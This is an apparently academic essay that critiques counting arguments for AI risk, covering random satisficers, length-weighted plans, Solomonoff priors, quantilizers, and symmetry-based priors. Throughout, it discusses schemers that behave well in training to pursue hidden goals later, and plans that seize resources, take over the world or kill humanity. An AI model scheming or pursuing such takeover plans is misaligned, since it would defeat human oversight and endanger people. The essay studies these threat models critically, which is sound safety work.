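A defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by adding Dreamland to the agent's options. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but points out that a defender who makes it gives up the counting argument. If the number of states in Dreamland is little evidence of what the agent will do, the fact that shutdown is a single state is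 little evidence either.

For a uniformly random satisficer, the reply fails for a different reason. Such an agent may well value all the Dreamland states equally, but it still counts each one as a separate option when it chooses. If 4 acceptable outcomes are in the rooms and 96 are in Dreamland, it goes to Dreamland with probability 96%. The Dreamland outcomes must reach the threshold for this to happen, so the agent must be able to finish its task and then count sheep. An engineer could in principle make a satisficer safer by adding harmless acceptable options, but carelessly adding dangerous ones would undo the effect.

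Thorstad also objects that relabelled goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, and permutations of those values don't affect what it does. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and seven other states at most 2 each. Only one permutation in eight puts the highest value on shutdown, but that doesn't show that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the others, which depends on how people trained it.

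Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her. A decent person ranks helping first. A crime comes first in three-quarters of the permutations of that ranking. Listing more crimes would raise this share without making the person any more likely to commit one.

The objection is strong against counts of goals, and Turner needs some reply to it before moving from a claim about most goals to one about most agents. It has much less force against counts of plans, because a satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, from the listed options that reach its threshold. If all four options in Thorstad's example reached the threshold, the satisficer would choose a crime three times in four. Adding another acceptable crime to the list would raise that to four times in five.

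### The dispute over counting arguments

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope started a wider dispute about this kind of reasoning. They criticized an argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later. According to this argument, training is likely to produce a schemer because so many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour. Belrose and Pope compared this to arguing that neural networks must fail on new data because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail elsewhere than work elsewhere. Yet trained networks often work well on new data. Belrose and Pope traced the mistake to the principle of indifference.

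The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted a count nobody should use. He thinks it is more sensible to count the programs or parameter settings that produce a behaviour, and simple functions have more of these. This count is consistent with networks doing well on new data. Whether it predicts schemers depends on how simple scheming is compared with the alternatives. Belrose and Pope's comparison shows that weighting all functions equally gives bad predictions about training, but it doesn't show what a better measure would predict.

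In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges connects the same error to creationist arguments about proteins. Creationists count the possible amino acid sequences, observe that very few work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one that does. But natural selection keeps improvements, and working proteins often resemble each other. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. Evolution can therefore get from one working protein to another without trying every possible sequence.

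According to Gyges, MIRI's case for expecting disaster rests on the same mistake. MIRI emphasizes that the space of possible minds is enormous and that only a small share of them would want what humans want. But developers train systems on human data and build on earlier systems whose properties they can study, rather than drawing minds from this space at random. Gyges accepts that a careless developer could still produce a dangerous system, but denies that the size of the space makes this inevitable.

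Some defenders reply that the size of the space is meant only to show that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. Gyges considers this a retreat from a stronger claim, and quotes a statement that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it. The phrase is weak evidence of the reasoning behind it, because someone could reach the same conclusion from a view about how training works. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that goals have unbounded degrees of freedom, which Gyges calls a better argument that still relies on counting.

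Turner has become more critical of some of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about optimal agents. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. He added that the later work with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically.

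These criticisms concern how an agent gets its goals. They do not show that a uniformly random satisficer is safe, because such an agent does draw its plans at random, whatever process gave it its goal. The probability measure it uses to draw them remains an open question. If a trained model proposes the plans, and the agent carries out the first one that reaches the threshold, the model's tendencies determine how likely each plan is to be chosen. We can then learn little about the risk by counting all possible plans.

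## Written plans weighted by length

One well-known claim about random plans weights them by length. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), Rob Bensinger imagines sampling from all the plans that anyone could write "in any extant formal language", with this weighting. We know only that carrying out the sampled plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger claims that carrying out the plan would, with very high probability, kill all humans.

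He gives three reasons. The goal is so hard that achieving it usually requires knowledge and capabilities that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. Almost regardless of the goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and eliminate potential threats. Human bodies are resources, as are the food, water and air we need, and we are potential threats because we could build a rival AI.

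Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not. His claim is therefore about how much weight the harmless plans have. In the risk formula, S contains the successful plans, D contains the plans that kill everyone, and m weights each plan by its length.

The first reason shows only that whoever carries out the plan could do great harm, and the other two explain why the plan would cause that harm. None of the three refers to length. Yet the phrase "in any extant formal language" implies that the conclusion holds whichever existing formal language we write the plans in. Whether that is plausible depends on how length weighting works.

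### Flipping coins until a plan is complete

Length weighting gives a written plan of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. These weights cannot be converted to probabilities if every string of bits is a plan. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the strings of each length have the same total weight, and the sum over all lengths is infinite.

The usual remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no complete plan is the beginning of another. In the same way, if 911 is a complete telephone number, no other number can start with 911. A small prefix-free code might contain the four plans 0, 10, 110 and 111, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. We can sample from it by flipping a fair coin and writing down 0 or 1 for each flip until the digits form a complete plan. In any prefix-free code the weights add up to at most one, because a sequence of coin flips can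 begin with at most one complete plan.

Length weighting also arises when long strings are sampled uniformly and a computer ignores everything after the first complete program. If the strings have 100 bits, a 10-bit program begins 2⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so the computer runs it with probability 2⁻¹⁰. A 20-bit program runs with probability 2⁻²⁰. Similarly, half of all four-move strings in the shutdown tree led to shutdown because the moves after "left" had no effect. If "left" counts as a complete one-bit plan and each plan on the right takes four bits, length weighting gives a risk of 1/3, the same as sampling those strings uniformly.

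Without a rule for ignoring the rest of the string, uniform sampling favors long strings over short ones. About half of all strings of at most 100 bits have exactly 100 bits, so an agent that samples them uniformly nearly always picks a long one.

Weighting plans by length makes duplicates less of a problem, because adding a detail makes a plan longer and so lowers its weight. In the example with nine harmless ways to deliver the medicine and 91 versions of the break-in, one for each start time, counting every entry once gave a risk of 91%. If all ten basic plans have the same length and stating a start time takes 7 more bits, each version of the break-in has 1/128 of the weight of a harmless plan. Together the 91 versions have 91/128 of that weight, so the risk is about 7%. But if the language has two equally long ways to write the same plan, that plan still gets twice the weight.

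The weights also depend on how we mark the end of a plan. For example, we can make any set of texts prefix-free by writing every bit twice and finishing with 01. A plan of 1,000 bits then takes 2,002, and a plan of 1,010 takes 2,022. This raises the ratio of the shorter plan's weight to the longer one's from 1,024 to about a million.

### Translating between languages

The invariance theorem seems to support Bensinger's phrase. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at versions of it in the 1960s. The theorem applies to universal languages, which can express any program, including an interpreter for any other language.

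Let A and B be two universal languages, and let c be the length of an interpreter for A written in B. Anything that takes n bits in A takes at most n + c bits in B, because we can write the interpreter first and then the original text. The same plan can have many descriptions, so define its weight in a language as the total weight of all texts that describe it. Each description in A has a counterpart in B that is c bits longer, so the plan's weight in B is at least 2⁻ᶜ times its weight in A. If an interpreter for B written in A takes d bits, the same argument works in the other direction:

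**2⁻ᶜ × weight in A ≤ weight in B ≤ 2ᵈ × weight in A**

Neither c nor d depends on the plan, so the two languages agree on all weights up to a constant factor.

When a program predicts a sequence by weighting hypotheses by length, its choice of language adds only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the language makes the true hypothesis 30 bits longer than a false rival. The true hypothesis then starts with about a billionth of the rival's weight. If it predicts every observation with certainty and the rival gives each one a probability of only 1/2, the two have equal weight after 30 observations, and the true hypothesis has more from then on.

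An agent that picks one plan and carries it out gets no such correction. Suppose it has two acceptable plans, a harmless one of 1,000 bits and a dangerous one of 1,010. The agent is 1,024 times as likely to pick the harmless plan. Now suppose that in another language the harmless plan still takes 1,000 bits but the dangerous one takes 980. The agent is then about a million times as likely to pick the dangerous plan.

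| Language | Harmless plan | Dangerous plan | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 1,000 bits | 1,010 bits | 0.1% |
| Shorter name for one dangerous step | 1,000 bits | 980 bits | 99.9999% |
| One-bit command for the dangerous plan | 1,001 bits | 1 bit | 100%, less about one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The language in the last row reserves the single bit 1 for the dangerous plan and puts a 0 in front of every text in the first language. It is still universal, and translating into it takes only one bit. Translating back takes about a thousand bits, because the interpreter has to contain the dangerous plan.

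Bensinger can fairly exclude that language, since nobody uses it. The second language is harder to exclude because it differs from the first by only 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary computer text. Existing programming languages differ by far more, depending on which operations they have short names for. If interpreters between two languages take 1,000 bits each way, or 125 characters, then under the theorem the odds of danger can change by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰². The bound then guarantees almost nothing, however large a majority we find in the first language.

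These differences may not average out over a huge number of plans, even if a language is as likely to have a short name for a harmless step as for a dangerous one, because a few short plans can have most of the weight under length weighting. Suppose the number of successful plans grows by half with each additional bit. Their combined weight then falls by a quarter with each bit, and the plans within 16 bits of the shortest length have 99% of the total. The risk then depends mainly on how the language happens to write those plans.

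So the theorem can't establish that the risk is similar in all existing languages. The risk could still be similar if the dangerous plans are shorter by much more than the differences between languages, but showing this requires an argument about the plans themselves.

### The search for a preferred machine

We could avoid the problem if one universal language were more natural than the rest. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural weighting of universal computers, each of which reads its input in its own language. He reasoned that contrived computers should be hard to emulate. If we feed random bits to one computer, there is some probability that it starts to behave exactly like another. More random bits may then make it behave like a third, and so on. If this random walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent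 at each computer would not depend on where it began, and would be a natural weight for that computer.

Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists over all universal computers. Applying the same computable relabelling of outputs to every computer, such as one that exchanges two texts, doesn't change the chance that one computer turns into another. A stable distribution would therefore have to give each computer the same weight as its relabelled version. But every computer has infinitely many relabelled versions, and infinitely many items can't share the same positive probability. Müller found that stable distributions exist for some smaller classes of computers, but somebody has to choose the class.

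For random choice among plans, the relevant relabelling swaps the harmless plan with the dangerous one. Müller's walk gives no reason to prefer a computer to an otherwise identical one with those two outputs swapped.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied how much the choice of language can affect an agent that does keep learning. They examined AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The length weighting applies to descriptions of the world, not to plans.

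Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, some universal language makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the expected future reward under the policy stays above a tiny amount. In that language, the shortest programs describe worlds that look normal until the agent departs from the policy, after which it never receives any reward again. The agent therefore never departs from the policy, and never learns that doing so would not have ended its reward. This can lock the agent into a useless policy or a dangerous one. Data would correct a system that only makes predictions, but they don't correct this agent, because its own choices determine which data it sees.

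### Whether success favours longer plans

One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted Bensinger's conclusion even with the language held fixed. The commenter didn't see why lethal plans should dominate a distribution weighted by simplicity if all we know is that the plan succeeds. A complete plan that involves taking over the world may well be more complex than a harmless plan for the same goal. The commenter suspected that Bensinger was implicitly assuming an AI that tries to maximize the probability of success. If the AI instead picks the first plan that seems good enough, whether it picks a dangerous one depends on its tendencies, which we would have to investigate.

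We can work out how much a higher chance of success is worth. If we sample a plan by length and then learn that it succeeded, the weight of each plan is multiplied by its chance of success. Suppose a harmless plan succeeds with probability p, and a dangerous addition of k bits raises this to p′. The odds of the dangerous version against the harmless one are then

**odds = 2⁻ᵏ × p′ / p**

Doubling a plan's chance of success makes up for exactly one bit of added length. If the harmless plan works half the time, even an addition that guarantees success can only double its chance, so the harmless version is still favored by 512 to 1 over a version with ten extra bits. If the harmless plan works one time in a million, an addition that guarantees success can make up for about 20 bits, or less than three characters.

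This supports the commenter's objection when a dangerous plan is a harmless one with extra steps. The objection is even stronger for a uniformly random satisficer, because once both versions are above the threshold, the dangerous one's higher chance of success doesn't make it more likely to be chosen.

The commenter also considered the reply that a plan that takes over everything may succeed in a great many variations, since small mistakes no longer matter. Suppose a takeover plan has 1,030 bits but works whatever the values of 50 of them. The 2⁵⁰ such plans together have the weight of a single 980-bit plan, so one of them is more likely to be chosen than a harmless 1,000-bit plan that works only if every bit is right. The commenter pointed out that this doesn't settle the matter if the takeover is so much more complex that its extra length outweighs the variations. Harmless plans can also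 be robust, for example if they include a check that catches errors.

### Short plans that build an AI

The calculation so far assumes that plans spell out their steps. But a plan can be short because it leaves the work to something else. Another commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* accepted Bensinger's claim for this reason. The commenter expected the sampled plan to consist of running some dubious program on a computer cluster and then doing whatever the program recommends. The program would create an extremely intelligent AI that nobody understands.

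Length weighting makes this expectation reasonable. Detailed instructions for whole-brain emulation might take a million bits. If a 10,000-bit program can train an AI that works out the instructions, length weighting favours it over the instructions themselves by 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Even if such programs are very rare among short texts, one that works is enough to outweigh all the detailed plans.

The commenter concluded that the argument is mostly circular, but allowed that others might disagree. Bensinger wanted to show that powerful AI is dangerous because successful plans are dangerous. But if successful plans are dangerous because they build powerful AI, the argument works only if we already know that an AI built this way would be dangerous. The commenter agreed that short programs are a terrible place to look for safe plans, but thought that reasoning about them gives poor intuitions about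 how AI will develop in practice. The commenter also expected such a plan to take over the world, but not necessarily to kill everyone.

Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world, and doesn't make the argument circular. He thought it would be interesting to know whether the plan works by building an AI, or an AI that builds another AI, but he still saw the core problem as the fact that most random short plans that succeed at sufficiently hard tasks kill us.

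He also explained why he prefers to say that the danger lies in sequences of actions rather than in short programs. People who think the program is dangerous may hope to contain it by giving it no means to act. But if the actions themselves are dangerous, it doesn't help to have humans carry out a plan the AI recommends.

Bensinger is right that the claim about sampled plans could be true whatever the mechanism, but the mechanism affects what the claim is evidence for. He had written that the danger is "in the task itself". If nearly all the weight belongs to plans that build an unknown AI, the danger comes from that AI's goals, and the task matters mainly because it is hard enough to make delegation the shortest plan. The claim would then be little evidence about the risk posed by an agent that writes out its steps in detail, or by one whose designers exclude plans that create other AIs.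 His point about human executors still holds, because a plan to run a program the executors don't understand and then follow its advice is no safer when humans carry it out.

### From sampled plans to trained systems

Bensinger needs a second claim to apply his argument about sampled plans to real AI. He expects current machine learning to lead to systems that are more like randomly sampled plans, in the ways that matter, than like plans made by a civilization of human geniuses. He adds in a footnote that neither kind of plan is a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. He argues that we are usually optimistic about plans because they are weak or because human brains made them, and he expects neither to be true of future AI.

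Quintin Pope, who later joined Nora Belrose in criticizing counting arguments, asked in the comments which distribution Bensinger had in mind. If "extant formal language" means a language that exists now, Pope saw no reason why weighting plans by their length in it should describe what training does, or describe training better than it describes human learning. He objected that any training process counts as random sampling under some distribution, so calling it random is uninformative until someone specifies the distribution. He cited a paper suggesting that training favours solutions that cluster together in a network's parameter space, and doubted that solutions cluster similarly in existing formal languages.

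Other commenters defended Bensinger. One pointed out that he had explicitly weighted plans by length, so critics were wrong to read him as ignoring training's tendency to favour simple solutions. Another replied that favouring short plans is very different from favouring simple models of the world, which then generate plans. This matters for the two-plan example above because a system with a simple model of the world may produce either a long plan or a short one.

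A third participant asked why it isn't enough that the AI's distribution differs from the human one, since an arbitrary distribution is unlikely to yield the same kinds of plans. Pope answered that people also differ in how they learn, without all ending up with incompatible values, and that training on human data gives networks some human-like tendencies. One participant suggested that Bensinger rephrase the argument to say that human plans come from a distribution with many special properties that large neural networks will lack. This version doesn't require length weighting, but it does require evidence about how far trained systems' plans differ from human ones.

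Alexander Turner raises a more general objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026). He distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that most goals give an agent reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. The second, which he calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger makes the second claim, and Turner argues that it requires a distribution over successful plans. Sampling plans by length and discarding the failures is one way an AI could select plans, so anyone who uses it is assuming something about how the AI decides.

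Turner accepts that the world determines how much an agent has to give up to be safe, meaning how much less likely the best safe plan is to succeed than the best plan overall. Whether an agent accepts the lower chance depends on the agent. Turner also leaves open a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success will by default lead to dangerous plans, partly because there are so many unsafe plans.

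A commenter on Turner's essay defended the original claim with an analogy. An open door connects two equal containers of gas. Closing the door will almost certainly fail to trap nearly all the particles on the left, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles put nearly all of them there. In principle, a device could trap them by tracking the particles and opening and shutting the door at the right moments, but that possibility doesn't refute the explanation. The commenter suggested that, similarly, "most programs that produce a mind-uploading device kill humanity" might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI does so, even though some distributions over programs would avoid that outcome. The commenter took no firm position on whether the two cases are alike, but thought that Turner's essay hadn't settled the question.

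Turner answered that it is still wrong to blame the space of programs instead of the way we generate a distribution over it. The analogy also has a weakness. Experiments with gases support the assumption that each particle is equally likely to be on either side, which makes the chance of at least 90 out of 100 being on the left about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. There is no comparable body of evidence that AI systems select programs in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ in Python or any other language. The commenter's explanation may be right, but the evidence would have to come from studying how AI systems produce plans.

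### An optimizer that can write only n bits

Length weighting is also relevant to how mild random selection is. A writer with the username itaibn0 has argued that a quantilizer sampling from the best fraction 2⁻ⁿ of its base distribution performs about as well as an optimizer picking the best strategy it can write in n bits, give or take a constant number of bits.

The argument requires every strategy that takes n bits to specify to make up at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the base distribution, for some constant c. Length weighting with a prefix-free code satisfies this. The language must also allow a strategy to be specified by a program that outputs it.

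To see that the quantilizer does at least as well, let x be the best strategy that an optimizer can write in n bits. By the assumption, x makes up at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the base distribution. The best fraction 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of that distribution therefore contains nothing worse than x, because x and the strategies better than it are enough to fill it. So a quantilizer that samples from this fraction always picks a strategy at least as good as x.

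The other direction uses a pseudo-random generator, a short program that produces a fixed list of results that look random. If the generator produces a long list of strategies that is a fair sample of the base distribution, about one strategy in 2ⁿ belongs to the best fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and the first of these will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ places. An optimizer can specify that strategy by giving its position in the list, which takes n bits plus a few more, together with the generator and an instruction to carry out the strategy at that position. The optimizer can therefore reach the quantilizer's cut-off with n bits plus a constant.

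For a quantilizer that samples from the best millionth or so, n is 20. The chance that none of the first 8 × 2²⁰ strategies on the list is good enough is about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. Writing down a position in that range takes 23 bits. The generator and the instruction add a length that is the same for every n.

itaibn0 drew a harsh conclusion. People at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally decided that this was unsatisfactory. If quantilizers amount to the same thing, they are a failure too.

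This claim is stronger than the argument supports. The constant is a problem here, as it is in the invariance theorem. A quantilizer that samples from the best 1% corresponds to an n of about 7. If the generator and the instruction take 500 bits, the argument only matches this quantilizer with an optimizer that can write about 507 bits, which is a far more powerful agent. The comparison is informative when n is much larger than the constant, but even then it covers only how well the two agents do on the stated goal. They can do equally well using different strategies, and one agent's strategies may do much more harm than the other's.

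The commenters concentrated on the base distribution. One pointed out that almost all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer sampling from them would need an extremely small q to do anything useful. If people instead steer the robot by joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer that samples from the best 25% of a model of their behaviour will do better than they did. The commenter agreed that this is technically equivalent to combining an imitator of humans with a superintelligent AI that can output only two bits, used as the imitator's random seed, but argued that two bits that select among human attempts at making coffee are much less worrying than two bits in a language where a short command can do anything. Another commenter concluded that quantilizers are safe or capable only relative to some base distribution, and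 asked which one itaibn0 was assuming.

itaibn0 answered that the argument needs only the encoding assumption, and that even a uniform distribution over long strategies might satisfy it. Some random strategies might begin by typing a short program into a computer and then switch the agent off, so that the rest of the strategy has no effect. This is the same mechanism that produced length weighting from uniform sampling of long strings. It depends on an environment in which a few early actions can make all the later ones irrelevant, and the robot on the floor would first have to reach the keyboard.

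For a uniformly random satisficer that weights plans by length, the fraction is the total weight of its acceptable plans. A goal as hard as Bensinger's might leave only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the weight acceptable. By itaibn0's argument, the satisficer is then comparable to an optimizer that can write about 10,000 bits, which was enough in the earlier example for a program that trains an AI. An easy goal that leaves a tenth of the weight acceptable corresponds to just over three bits, so the constant dominates the comparison.

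## Whether symmetry singles out a natural measure

Here, a natural measure is one that the problem itself fixes, so that people who describe the problem in different ways arrive at the same weights. Length weighting fails this test because its weights depend on the language, and equal weighting of a continuous quantity fails because its weights depend on the scale. Symmetry looks more promising. People who number the faces of a fair die differently still agree that each face has a probability of 1/6, because the die has the same shape whichever way we turn it.

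### Jaynes's straws

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes used symmetry to defend one answer to Bertrand's chord problem. He imagined a long straw tossed at random onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size, its position or which way the observer faces. Jaynes reasoned that if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on these details. Two observers who differ only in such a detail have the same knowledge, so they must assign the same probabilities.

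Invariance under rotation, which means that the direction the observer faces makes no difference, restricts the choice of measure least. It requires only that a chord's midpoint be equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.

To apply scaling, Jaynes compared a circle with a smaller one that has the same centre. A straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger one, so the distribution of chords in the larger circle determines the distribution in the smaller. If size is irrelevant, the two distributions must have the same form. In a circle of radius 1, a chord then passes within distance d of the centre with probability dᵏ, for some positive number k, and the chance of a long chord is 1/2ᵏ. The distribution behind Bertrand's answer of 1/3 does not have this form, so scaling excludes it, but scaling allows both 1/2 (k = 1) and 1/4 (k = 2).

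For translation, he considered two circles of equal size, one slightly to the side of the other. Among straws that point in a given direction, moving the circle changes every straw's position relative to the centre by the same amount. Only a measure that gives equal weight to equal ranges of distance is unchanged by this shift, so k is 1 and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes points out that translation invariance alone gives this result. Scaling is then a check, because the problem would have no solution if the two requirements conflicted.

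Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tried the experiment. They tossed broom straws from a standing position at a circle five inches across until 128 had landed on it. They sorted the chords into ten ranges of length, and the counts fitted the prediction very closely.

Jaynes attributed this result to the throwers' lack of skill, not to ignorance. If the straws produced any other distribution of chord lengths, the results would have to differ between slightly different circles, and people who can't be sure of hitting the circle at all don't have that much control. Having no reason to prefer one event over another, he wrote, "is not enough to make them occur equally often". He accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution on a given circle. A program that selects plans is such a machine, so the experiment gives no reason to expect an invariant distribution from it.

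### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the same three symmetries can support all of Bertrand's answers. Jaynes throws a straw, which determines a line and hence the midpoint of the chord. Drory instead imagines throwing darts, each with a straw impaled on it. Wherever a dart lands inside the circle, the thrower turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If we move the circle, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes. Translation invariance therefore requires the midpoint to be equally likely to fall in any two regions of equal area, which gives the answer 1/4.

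Drory uses a spinner to get 1/3. An experimenter starts at the centre, spins a needle, walks in that direction to the edge, spins again, and draws a line through that point in the new direction. Angles do not depend on the circle's size, and the procedure can start only after the circle's position is settled, so scaling and translation add no restriction. But the problem doesn't specify which way the experimenter faces at either spin. If the result can't depend on either of these directions, both angles must be uniformly distributed.

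Drory tested a variant by balancing a thin stick upright on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were long. If the probability were 1/2, about 182 should have been long. Drory concludes that Jaynes's experiment could not have confirmed an independent argument, because Jaynes had built the act of throwing straws into his equations. On this view, symmetry helps us calculate the probabilities for a given procedure but does not select the procedure.

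Shackel reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of Bertrand's question. Jaynes's argument requires that a straw that picks out a chord in one circle also picks out the chord along the same line in every other circle it crosses. Bertrand asked about any circle, and his question doesn't link the chords of different circles. According to Shackel, Jaynes solved a narrower problem about lines scattered across a plane.

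### The notion of size

Jaynes's answer holds for that narrower problem. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, notes that, apart from a constant factor, only one measure on the lines of a plane is invariant under all rotations and translations. He also responds to Shackel's criticism of his and Aerts's proposal to average over every possible way of throwing a stick.

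Suppose the stick lands somewhere on a scale from 0 to 2, and we know nothing about which positions the thrower favours. Shackel considered averaging over all probability measures, treating each as equally likely. But the set of probability measures has no natural measure either, so Shackel argued that the same paradox arises for that set and starts a regress.

Sassoli de Bianchi replies that we don't need to choose a single measure at that level. If we cut the scale into cells of equal length and require that rearranging the cells doesn't change how we weight the possible ways of throwing, then every cell has the same average probability. All weightings that meet this requirement give the same average, the uniform distribution on the scale, and therefore the same answer.

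The argument still depends on the cells having equal length, and Sassoli de Bianchi proves that averaging can't supply a notion of length. A distribution that doesn't change when equal cells are rearranged must be uniform. If we then squeeze the half from 0 to 1 into the range from 0 to 1/2, and stretch the other half to fill the rest, the range from 0 to 1/2 has a probability of 1/2, but a uniform distribution would give it 1/4. So no probability distribution is invariant under both rearranging and stretching.

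He argues that the physical object determines the notion of size. A stick is a straight line, so its measure is the one that rotations and translations leave unchanged. For two pebbles on the edge of the circle, equal arcs have equal weight, and for one pebble inside it, equal areas do. The resulting probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi had likewise claimed that indifference gives a unique answer if we apply it at the level where the randomization actually occurs.

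Gyenis and Rédei try to defuse the paradox more abstractly. They base equal weighting on the Haar measure, which stays the same under a group's own transformations, just as rotating a circle leaves the length of an arc unchanged. They accept that two such measures can disagree after a relabelling, but deny that relabelling an event changes its probability, because someone who switches to the other uniform measure has adopted a different model. They therefore think the paradox leaves the principle of indifference intact and fits how scientists ordinarily use probability. They also argue that no version of the principle can guarantee accurate descriptions or successful predictions.

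That removes the contradiction, but we still have to choose between models. A planning problem specifies a goal and a threshold, but no physical process, such as throwing an object, that could guide the choice.

### Symmetries of a planning problem

A symmetry of a planning problem is a way of exchanging plans that leaves everything relevant unchanged, so each plan has the same expected utility and does the same harm as its replacement. Suppose the agent with the medicine has four acceptable plans: van A, van B, air freight and the break-in at the customs database. If the vans are identical, exchanging them is a symmetry, but exchanging air freight and the break-in is not, because the break-in is a crime.

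The same test applies to labels for actions. Swapping "left" and "right" in a robot's plans is a symmetry on an empty floor but not beside a staircase. Swapping the two words everywhere, including in our description of what each action does, never changes the problem, but it doesn't restrict the weights either, since every plan keeps its weight under a new name. Jaynes made the same distinction. His first equation relates two descriptions whether or not a symmetry exists, and only the second depends on the two problems being equivalent.

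A set of symmetries forms a group if it contains the reverse of each symmetry and the result of doing any two in succession. A measure m is invariant under the group if

**m(gA) = m(A)**

for every symmetry g and every set of plans A, where gA is the set that g turns A into. On a finite list, if some symmetry in the group can turn any plan into any other, invariance forces all plans to have equal weight. But the only symmetry in the medicine example exchanges the vans. Invariance requires van A and van B to have equal weight and leaves the weight of the break-in open.

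This holds for every planning problem in which both kinds of plan are acceptable. If an invariant measure gives positive weight to both kinds, multiplying the weight of every dangerous plan by a positive number c gives another invariant measure, because symmetries exchange dangerous plans only with other dangerous plans. The odds of danger become c times as large, so symmetry allows any risk strictly between 0 and 1. With equal weights on the four plans, the risk is 25%. Multiplying the dangerous plan's weight by 27 raises the risk to 27/30, or 90%, and the vans still have equal weight.

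Ignoring some of the differences between plans would add symmetries, but it can also treat harmless and dangerous plans as equivalent. In the electricity example, plans draw between 1 and 100 units, and those that draw more than 50 cut off a hospital. If doubling every quantity had to leave the weights unchanged, the weight per unit would be proportional to 1/r, as on the logarithmic scale, and the risk would be 0.151. But doubling turns a harmless plan that draws 30 units into a dangerous one that draws 60. Jaynes could ignore the circle's size because Bertrand hadn't specified it, but this problem does specify the hospital's needs.

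If a measure must respect too many symmetries, no measure qualifies. Jaynes conceded that he did not see how to apply his method unambiguously to von Mises's wine-and-water puzzle. He suggested that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no solution could satisfy all the resulting requirements.

### The Jeffreys prior

Statisticians have another way to stop the choice of scale from affecting the result. The Jeffreys prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to a range of parameter values if data could more easily tell those values apart. (A prior is a distribution that someone adopts before seeing the data.)

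Suppose policies differ only in the probability p that the agent overrides a safety valve each hour. All of them are acceptable, but those with p above 0.9 are dangerous. If p is chosen uniformly, the risk of choosing a dangerous policy is 0.1.

Over 1,000 hours, the observed share of overrides typically differs from p by about 0.016 if p is 0.5, but by only about 0.003 if p is 0.01. Small differences in p are therefore easier to detect near the ends of the range. Fisher information measures how sharply data discriminate between nearby values of a parameter. For a single yes-or-no observation, it is 1/(p(1 − p)). The Jeffreys prior makes the density proportional to its square root:

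**density of p = 1 / (π√(p(1 − p)))**

This is the same as giving equal weight to equal ranges of the angle whose sine is √p. The angle runs from 0 to 90 degrees, and p is above 0.9 when the angle is above about 71.6 degrees. The risk is therefore 18.4/90, or about 0.205.

A smooth relabelling of p does not affect this result. If u = g(p), the Fisher information about p is the information about u multiplied by the square of g′. Its square root is therefore multiplied by |g′|, the factor in the change-of-variables rule. A designer working with p and another working with the odds p/(1 − p) would both get 0.205.

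But the prior still depends on which observations we use to tell policies apart. The table gives the risk for the same policies under four monitoring systems.

| What the monitor records | Chance that p is above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent overrides the valve, separately for each hour | 0.205 |
| Only whether it does so at least once in two hours | 0.064 |
| Only whether it does so in both of two hours | 0.287 |
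| The number of hours until the first override, with p at least 0.01 | 0.109 |

In the second row, for example, the monitor records an override with probability 1 − (1 − p)². This is above 0.99 when p is above 0.9, so we apply the angle rule to 0.99 instead of 0.9. The last row needs a minimum value for p, because otherwise the values near zero would have infinite total weight. Lowering the minimum to 0.0001 reduces the risk to 0.062.

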